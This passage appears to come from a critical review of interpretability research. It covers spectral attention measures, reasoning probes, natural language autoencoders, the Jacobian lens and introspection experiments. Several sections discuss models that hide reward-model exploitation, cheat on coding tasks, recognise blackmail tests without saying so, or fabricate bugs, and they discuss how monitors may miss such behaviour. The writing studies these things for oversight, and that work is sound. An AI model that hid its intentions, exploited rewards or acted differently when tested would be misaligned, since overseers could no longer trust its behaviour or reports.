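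Furuya and Tanimura varied how much reasoning the model had to do. On a set of maths problems, StALT was lowest for the base version of Qwen3-4B, higher for the trained version without written reasoning, and highest when the trained version wrote out its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, however, turning on written reasoning lowered StALT to the base model's level, although accuracy rose substantially. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long stretches of recall dilute the average. That could be true, but it means a higher StALT does not reliably indicate more reasoning.

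In another experiment, they put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt, which should leave the model with less to work out. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect answers as they supplied more of the solution. The average over all answers fell when they gave half the solution, but was close to its starting level when they gave all of it. They interpret the drop within each group as a sign that the model reasons less.

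The same pattern could appear if some problems moved from one group to the other. Suppose four problems have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model solves the first two. The averages are 3.5 for solved problems and 1.5 for unsolved ones. If help lets the model solve the third problem, the averages become 3 and 1. Both have fallen, although no problem's score has changed. Following the same problems across conditions would show whether their scores fall.

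### Attention as a network

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, treats the tokens in a text as points in a network, with attention weights as the strengths of the links. He averages the attention from token i to token j with the attention from j to i, then averages over the parallel attention heads in a layer. This gives a table of link strengths W. The next step is to compute the graph Laplacian:

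L = D − W

D is a table with each token's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors of L are patterns of values over the tokens, ordered from smooth to jagged. In a smooth pattern, strongly linked tokens have similar values, and in a jagged one they differ. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which is larger for more jagged patterns. Any set of activations is a mixture of these patterns, and the squared size of each component is its energy. Noël's main measures are:

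- Fiedler value: the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is higher when the network is better connected
- high-frequency energy ratio: the share of energy in the more jagged half of the patterns
- spectral entropy: −Σ p log p, where p is each pattern's share of the energy
- smoothness: 1 − Σ W_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² / (λ_max Σ ‖x_i‖²), where x_i is token i's activation and the first sum covers each pair of tokens once

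Suppose there are two tokens, and the second gives 0.4 of its attention to the first. The first can't attend to a later token, so the link strength is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2. The eigenvalues of L are then 0 and 0.4, so the Fiedler value is 0.4. If the activations are the single numbers 3 and 1, the total energy is 3² + 1² = 10. The smooth pattern has energy (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 and the jagged one has (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. The high-frequency ratio is therefore 0.2, the entropy is about 0.50, and the smoothness is 1 − (0.2 × 4)/(0.4 × 10) = 0.8. If both activations were 2, the high-frequency ratio would be zero.

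These measures can describe any text. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), for example, applies three of them to sequences of numbers. Noël used the measures to distinguish valid from invalid proofs of competition problems, written in the proof-checking language Lean. He gave finished proofs to seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results concern how a model processes someone else's reasoning, not how it produces its own.

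The differences were large. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, ranged from 2.09 to 3.30 for the best measure in each model. If the groups were bell-shaped with equal size and spread, a single cut-off would classify about 85% of proofs correctly at 2.09 and 95% at 3.30. This agrees well with the reported accuracies of 85–96%, compared with about 57% for always choosing "invalid".

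The reported accuracies are optimistic, because Noël chose the cut-off on the same proofs he scored. On held-out proofs, accuracy was 74–84%. In nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and cut-off on separate proofs, it was 83–86%. He attributes the gap to calibration, arguing that the stricter test has no access to the target data. But nested cross-validation also tunes on proofs from the same collection, so overfitting seems more likely. An accuracy of 83–86% is still well above 57%.

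A more serious problem is that people wrote the 154 valid proofs in the original dataset and models wrote the 300 invalid ones, so the measures could be detecting authorship rather than validity. Noël ran two controls for this. In one, he compared 16 model-written proofs that were logically sound but had failed for technical reasons with 16 that contained real errors. The Fiedler value separated the two groups (d = 1.30), but the other measures did not do so reliably, perhaps because the sample was small.

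In the other control, he altered 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. The high-frequency ratio in the smallest Llama model rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10). This is good evidence that authorship isn't the whole explanation, though an effect of that size would allow only about 71% accuracy in distinguishing altered proofs from originals. The edits may also make the text less predictable, and a model might respond to that without detecting an error in the logic. Testing edits that keep the proof valid, such as replacing a lemma with an equivalent but unusual one, would help separate the effect of unpredictable text from that of faulty logic.

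The differences between models also suggest that the measures respond to something simpler than validity. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, tied for the best held-out accuracy, while Mistral-7B had the lowest. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to check competition proofs better than one with seven billion, though Mistral uses a different kind of attention, which may explain part of its result.

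Noël also relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid because Lean had rejected them only for reasons such as timeouts. The number varies by model, although a proof's validity does not depend on which model reads it. If the spectral scores helped decide which labels to change, the new labels would favour the method. He had 51 of these proofs checked by hand, with good agreement, but an audit of proofs chosen without reference to the scores would be more convincing.

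The effect was smaller on ordinary written reasoning (d = 0.78). This figure is more relevant to monitoring a chain of thought, and would correspond to about 65% accuracy with a single cut-off.

### Following a probe through the reasoning

Researchers can also run a trained probe at every token and study how its score changes. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, did this in seven reasoning models to predict whether the final response would be harmful or a maths answer would be wrong. Their probe converts each token's activation into a new list z, then keeps the largest value so far in each position:

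pooled z at token t = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_t)

If three tokens give (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1), the pooled list is (2, 3), the largest value in each position. A probe that uses only the last token gets (2, 1), which leaves out the earlier 3. The probe computes a probability from the pooled list at each token, and the sequence of these probabilities is the trajectory.

Pooling made a large difference for harmful responses. The average AUROC was 0.72 from the last token, 0.91 from the average over tokens and 0.925 from the maximum. The highest figure, 0.974, came from averaging in Qwen3-14B, but the last token already reached 0.934 in that model, so averaging added only 0.04, compared with 0.19 overall.

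These probes may detect harmful content in the request more than the model's intention to comply. Probes trained to recognise harmful text did almost as well as probes trained on the model's own responses. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes have extracted the concept of harmfulness. That is plausible, but a model can represent a harmful topic without planning a harmful response. The most useful test cases are the 3–12% of responses where the written reasoning and the final response differ in harmfulness. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40% of these, and adding trajectory information made no significant difference.

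The trajectory helped more when the original probe did badly. The researchers trained a second classifier on features such as the trajectory's trend, variability and final value. In the 34 tests where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier added 21.7 points on average. Some of that gain may come from correcting a reversed score. In Gemma-4-12B, for example, the second classifier raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.307 to 0.802, but reversing the original score would have raised it to 0.693.

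Maths errors were harder to predict. The original probes achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on the MATH benchmark. Predictions were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that instability appears almost immediately in reasoning that goes wrong. But the model has read the whole problem by then, so the probe may be detecting how hard the problem is. The features that best predicted maths errors described how much the score fluctuated, while those for harmful responses described where it settled. The top ten features for the two tasks did not overlap, so there is little sign of a general signature of reasoning going wrong.

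### When the answer comes before the explanation

Boppana and colleagues found that probes could often predict a model's final answer before its written reasoning revealed it. They call such reasoning "performative" and measure it by subtracting the accuracy of a language model that reads only the text from the probe's accuracy at the same point. For example, if the probe predicts 80% of final answers correctly after a tenth of the reasoning and the text-only model predicts 45%, the gap is 35 percentage points.

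This method also depends on pooling. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to attend to averaged 88% accuracy on general-knowledge questions over the whole course of the reasoning. Probes that read a single token never exceeded 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The information is therefore spread over the text, and reading a single activation would falsely suggest that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

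The gap was larger on easy questions. It seems to depend on difficulty relative to the model's ability, since smaller models used more of their reasoning to reach an answer on the same questions. A confident model would show this pattern if it could answer at once but had learned to write out its reasoning anyway. Boppana and colleagues say that "performative" does not imply deception.

Words such as "wait" were about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, which supports the idea that they reflect real uncertainty. But individual uses did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" is better evidence that a question is hard for the model than that the model is changing its answer at that moment.

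Stopping early tests whether the remaining text affects the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On the graduate-level questions, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Most of the text after that point was unnecessary for the answer, but the small loss on the easier questions suggests that the model sometimes corrected itself later.

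## Translating activations into words

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect, such as whether a response will be harmful. Researchers investigating strange behaviour often don't know which property to look for. Several methods therefore translate an activation into words without requiring researchers to choose a label in advance.

Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model (the "reader") to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. To get examples with known answers, researchers give the model under study an instruction, such as to bring up a paradox about quantum mechanics. They then record an activation and write a question whose answer follows from the instruction. The trained reader can answer new questions, but each question also hints at an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised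 Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained readers of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one reader invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The main method in that paper does without the question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a new activation ĥ. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the average reconstruction loss:

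‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose the activations are the numbers 2 and 6. Guessing their mean, 4, for both gives a mean squared error of 4. Rebuilding them as 3 and 5 gives a mean squared error of 1, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

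An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus read the text behind each activation and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating Opus's guesses about another model, and later training rewards its descriptions for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, not for whether they are true.

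### False descriptions that rebuild well

The two models could develop a private code in which the words no longer mean what they appear to. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score rose. In runs with the summaries, paraphrasing a description, reordering it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

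A description can still be false when read literally. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description falsely included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* among the sources mentioned. A wrong title from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor because it narrows down the topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction suffered more from the loss of true claims than false ones, but false claims on the right topic also helped. The differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

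Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims about the text as substantial. The rate stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so a higher reconstruction score does not indicate fewer errors. Claims about broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. However, these comparisons cover only claims that a reader can check against the text. The study gives no error rate for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the reason for using the method.

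The researchers instead checked individual findings in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that early on it represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the team to search the training data, where they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

In another case, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus answered 42 without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model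 used, although the behaviour was fragile and did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

The method also helped AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide this. Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause of its behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so its weights already contained the hidden information, and it might have supplied that information without finding it in the activation. But verbalizers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation matters.

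### Unspoken awareness of a test

In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, where an engineer is about to retire the model, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested. But the description of an activation from its response included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and had a language model judge whether any description mentioned a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

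By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a response. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of responses, and a rate of one in a hundred would flag 39%. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

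They also tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. In all six evaluations they tried, it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. In eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise.

These checks show that the descriptions respond to something related to testing, but they can't distinguish a belief about being tested from its usual cues. The steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so a verbalizer reading the altered activation should mention tests whatever the model believes. The realistic rewrites turned exam questions into casual requests, which changes the format as well as the plausibility. Some descriptions that counted as aware only named a style, such as "GPQA-style question".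 A student can recognise an old exam question without thinking they are sitting an exam. Exam-style questions from real users who want help with homework would be a useful comparison.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, use a simpler method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into a ranked list of single words instead of a paragraph. It doesn't need a second language model, so its output is less likely to contain made-up content.

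The derivation starts with a small change δ to the activation of token t at layer l. The later layers carry this change forward, and the final-layer activation of a later token t′ shifts by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) × δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The model multiplies the final activation by a fixed table, W_U, to get word scores, so multiplying the change in the final activation by W_U gives the effect of δ on the score of every word the model might produce.

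In a single context, this effect mixes what the activation represents with the use the model is making of it. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over all tokens t, the same and all later tokens t′, and 1,000 prompts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, and changes the score of "eight" by 6, 0 and −3. The averages are 3 and 1, so the lens associates the direction with "spider", although in the first context it did more for "eight". With J_l for the averaged table, the readout is

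lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_l × h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_l gives the older logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last.

Each word has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The limit matters because the vocabulary has more words than the activation has dimensions, so without it, these sums might produce any activation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The readouts become meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers, and after about 92% they mostly predict the next word.

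### Five properties of a workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised processes that work in parallel and without awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processes. Gurnee and colleagues looked for five properties of such a workspace in the J-space.

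People can report what is in the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before it answered, and swapping the soccer vector for the rugby vector changed the answer to "Rugby". This result was close to guaranteed, because the lens directions are chosen for their effect on words. For a more informative test, the researchers obtained concept vectors by a different method and split each into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

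However, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length, and the J-space part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result therefore shows a larger effect per unit of length. In a related experiment, they injected a concept and asked the model to name it. The remainder had little effect even at several times the strength, so scaling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

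The model should also have some control over the contents. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Suppression worked less well. In tests with 40 concepts, the concept that the model was told not to think about still reached the top five in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the model before assistant training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may be detecting its failure to suppress the concept, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction alone could produce these words.

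Questions with an unstated middle step provide evidence that the model reasons with the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This is expected if the model works out the answer from the middle step, and it counts against the possibility that the swap worked only because the spider vector contains some of "eight".

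Broadcasting requires that many processes can use the same content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which a single swap from France to China correctly changes the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which used sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the success rate to 53%. The swap worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The researchers made each swap at every token and across many layers, so the successes show that different processes read a common format, but not that they read a single shared copy.

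The last property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing should bypass the workspace. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This held across eight passages. But the swap affected only the tokens of the question, so the model could still pick up Spanish from the passage when continuing it.

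A similar experiment used line lengths, which the model must track to know where to break a line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens output, and swapping one for another changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text, the numbers were absent and the swap did nothing. The useful finding is that the numbers were absent, since a swap can hardly have an effect when there is nothing to exchange.

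### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They spared the directions for the ten words the model was most likely to say next, so that the ablation would not simply block its output. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. In the strongest version of the ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell from near perfect to near zero. Scores for sentiment, grammar, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance at summarising, translating, decoding ciphers and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

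The tasks do not divide as cleanly as the summary suggests, because performance also collapsed on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall that few people would call higher-order reasoning. Performance held up only on tasks that let the model choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while most of the tasks where it collapsed required the model to produce its own words. Removing directions tied to words might make that harder, since the ablation spared only the directions for the most likely next words, not for words needed later. Multiple-choice versions of the questions that require an intermediate step would help distinguish this explanation from a loss of higher-order reasoning.

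Results on school maths problems favour the researchers' interpretation. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing out the steps takes more words. This is expected if written steps can replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

The ablation also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The same thing happened when Claude described an imagined person waiting for bad news. The J-space seems to support experiential language in general, so the change is weak evidence about any experience Claude might have.

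### Words that suggest intentions

The lens could be useful for safety if it exposed plans that a model does not write down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of Anthropic's test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). Awareness of the test probably contributed to its good behaviour, but the edited model still declined to blackmail in the large majority of runs. However, the researchers compared it with the unedited model, not with one that had lost 28 unrelated directions.

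In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, the words decoded from activations at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". In its summary, Anthropic interprets these words as signs of a malicious goal. However, many of them already appeared when the model had trained only on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may partly reflect a topic the model has come to associate with coding.

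A training experiment gives better evidence that such words can affect behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Its dishonesty score, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, which involved deceptive role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

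### What the invited experts accept and dispute

Anthropic published responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The most enthusiastic are the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark. They accept that the J-space makes information globally available, which is one of their two conditions for a conscious machine, and they see preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. In their view, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace.

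Dehaene and Naccache are less sure about "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. In response to their comments, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the blend changed, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active vectors was high compared with the three or four items in human working memory. In further tests, only about six unrelated words from a list were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Claude also differs from humans in having no body, no lasting memory of a conversation and no loops within a single pass through its layers.

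Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these representations form a unified stream, in which contents compete for space and influence what enters next. A full global workspace would also need specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. Butlin and colleagues point out that a method that searches for directions with large effects on output may well find them even if each works through a separate mechanism.

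Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared machinery. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive, because the researchers chose the heads by average scores and the heads may relay only fragments of the J-space. They still regard the study as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on internal mechanisms. They remain very uncertain whether it feels like anything to be such a model, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

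A third commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads research on language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

### Loudness without the answer

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) fitted the lens to two open models that reason about how to move through a grid. They defined the "loudness" of a topic as the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a list of words about it. The list for direction had several hundred entries, including "left" and its translations. They then trained probes to predict which way the model would move if it had to stop reasoning at a given token.

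Louder tokens were easier to decode. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens identified direction with 75% accuracy on the loudest tokens and 66% on random ones, where guessing would give 25%. The trend held when the researchers excluded direction words and their neighbours. The loudness of the grid-layout topic did not predict accuracy for direction, so loudness is not just a sign that a token carries a lot of information in general.

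But the lens was poor at identifying the move itself. The move it ranked highest of the four was correct only 27% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Dimofte and colleagues could use the lens to detect that the model was processing direction, but they needed a trained probe to identify which direction. A word such as "fraud" in a safety audit could be ambiguous in a similar way, because the model might be planning a fraud, suspect one or have only read about one. The result may not apply to Claude, because Dimofte and colleagues fitted their lenses on grid problems alone, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a broad range of text to separate a concept from its use in one setting.

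## Asking a model to report its own internal state

When a J-lens readout is ambiguous, researchers could ask the model what it is doing. Its answer would be a second measurement with different weaknesses. A probe may react to a word in the prompt, while a self-report may reflect habits the model learned in training.

Conversation alone can't show whether a model's report of its internal state is accurate. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can give a convincing description whether or not anything inside them matches it. For example, a model that says it tried several rhymes may only be repeating what poets say. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's account of how it produced a piece of "creative" writing is not valid introspection.

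Human introspection is also a disputed standard. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists consider it closely related to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

### Injecting a known thought

To mark a self-report right or wrong, researchers need to know what the model should be reporting. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, arranged this by adding a concept to the activations himself, a technique he calls concept injection. The main experiment, on Anthropic's Claude models, goes as follows:

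1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activation at the colon after "Assistant". Subtract the average activation for 100 other words. The result is the vector for bread, a difference of means like those used for steering.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector at one layer, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Start at the line break before the words "Trial 1" and continue until the answer ends. The text of the prompt does not change.
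4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answer. It passes if it is coherent, says yes and names the right concept, without naming the concept before claiming to notice something.
6. Run the same conversation with no vector and count how often the model says yes anyway.

### Hits and false alarms

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at its best settings, a strength of 2 and a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. With fifty trials per setting, that is about ten passes, consistent with a true rate of 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many settings also inflates the figure somewhat. But luck is a poor explanation for the passes, because a model would rarely name the right word by chance, and the released models never reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without injection.

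An injection strength of 4 worked about as well as 2, but very strong injections made answers incoherent. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after saying the word.

Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other Claude models, whose results did not clearly follow their general ability. Some versions trained to refuse less often had many false alarms. The base models, which had no assistant training, also had many, and none of them gave more correct reports than false ones. Hit rates need to be compared with false-alarm rates, because a model that answers yes on 30% of trials both with and without injection has detected nothing. *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, a study of the open model Gemma 3 27B, counts a model as introspective only if its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

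Lindsey also varied the vector and the question. The table gives the results for Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Random vector, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept vector; if the model detects nothing, it may discuss any concept it likes | Noticed in 18% of 50 trials |
| Concept vector; the model is asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | Yes in 42% of 50 trials, against 20% without injection |

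The second condition gives the model another way to bring up bread, to test whether it answers yes because that lets it mention bread. If so, the rate of yes answers should have fallen, but it hardly did. The third condition is closer to ordinary use because the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. The rate of yes answers doubled, but only two of the fifty answers suggested that the model had recognised what was injected. So most of the ability Lindsey measured depends on telling the model about injected thoughts beforehand.

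### Why the order of the words matters

Lindsey's scoring excludes answers in which the model mentions the injected concept before reporting an injected thought. A model that has already mentioned bread, for example, could infer the injection from its own words, as could anyone reading the transcript. If the model instead opens with "I notice what appears to be an injected thought", the preceding text is identical to that of a trial without injection, so the model can't have inferred the injection from it. The difference must have reached the answer through the activations.

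A model's report can be accurate and depend on its internal state without showing self-knowledge. In Lindsey's example, researchers push a model towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the push makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate, and a different push would have changed it, but the model did not recognise its state before it said the word. Lindsey therefore also requires the model to represent a fact about its own state and base the report on that representation.

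A yes-or-no question is harder to pass by accident, because a vector for bread should raise the probability of the word "bread", not "yes". To check that the vectors don't raise the probability of "yes" in general, Lindsey injected them while asking twenty questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Yes answers did not become more common. He treats this as indirect evidence of the further step and acknowledges that he did not find the representation itself.

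Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because the injection continues while the model answers. A model that has said yes would tend to talk about bread anyway, as steered models do. Lindsey accepts this and considers the initial yes the more interesting result.

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the researcher fills in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually says it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier activations,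 but it could be checking only whether the word fits the context, which wouldn't require any representation of an intention. Injection worked best a little over halfway through the model, at a different layer than in the previous experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. These percentages exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which were frequent at high strengths and in late layers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm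 rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, and one of the two most common in the false alarms of a Claude version that Lindsey tested. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a default. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 theory that people sense that something has happened in their minds and make up the details afterwards.

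The "apple" answers alone don't establish this. A model that could sometimes read the concept would make the same errors if it gave a default answer whenever it couldn't. Better evidence is that Qwen named the concept much less often when the injection stopped at the end of the question, which suggests that its right answers came mostly from steering during the reply. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept word. At the layer where this helped naming most, the rate at which Qwen named the concept rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points.

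Their controls also show that an injection can make a model say yes when the correct answer is no. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at a setting where it did distinguish the two, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any of these, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe that some detection is genuine. Lindsey's twenty questions would not have revealed the problem, because they looked nothing like the injection prompt.

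In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) report more success with identifying content. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied the injection, but its middle layers favoured "yes" more than usual before the last layers weakened the signal. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give.

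A detector that registers only a disturbance could not provide that much information. But Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection raises the probability of the concept's name whether or not the model recognises anything, so the information may come from steering alone. The same objection applies to the correct names in Lindsey's results.

### Simpler explanations

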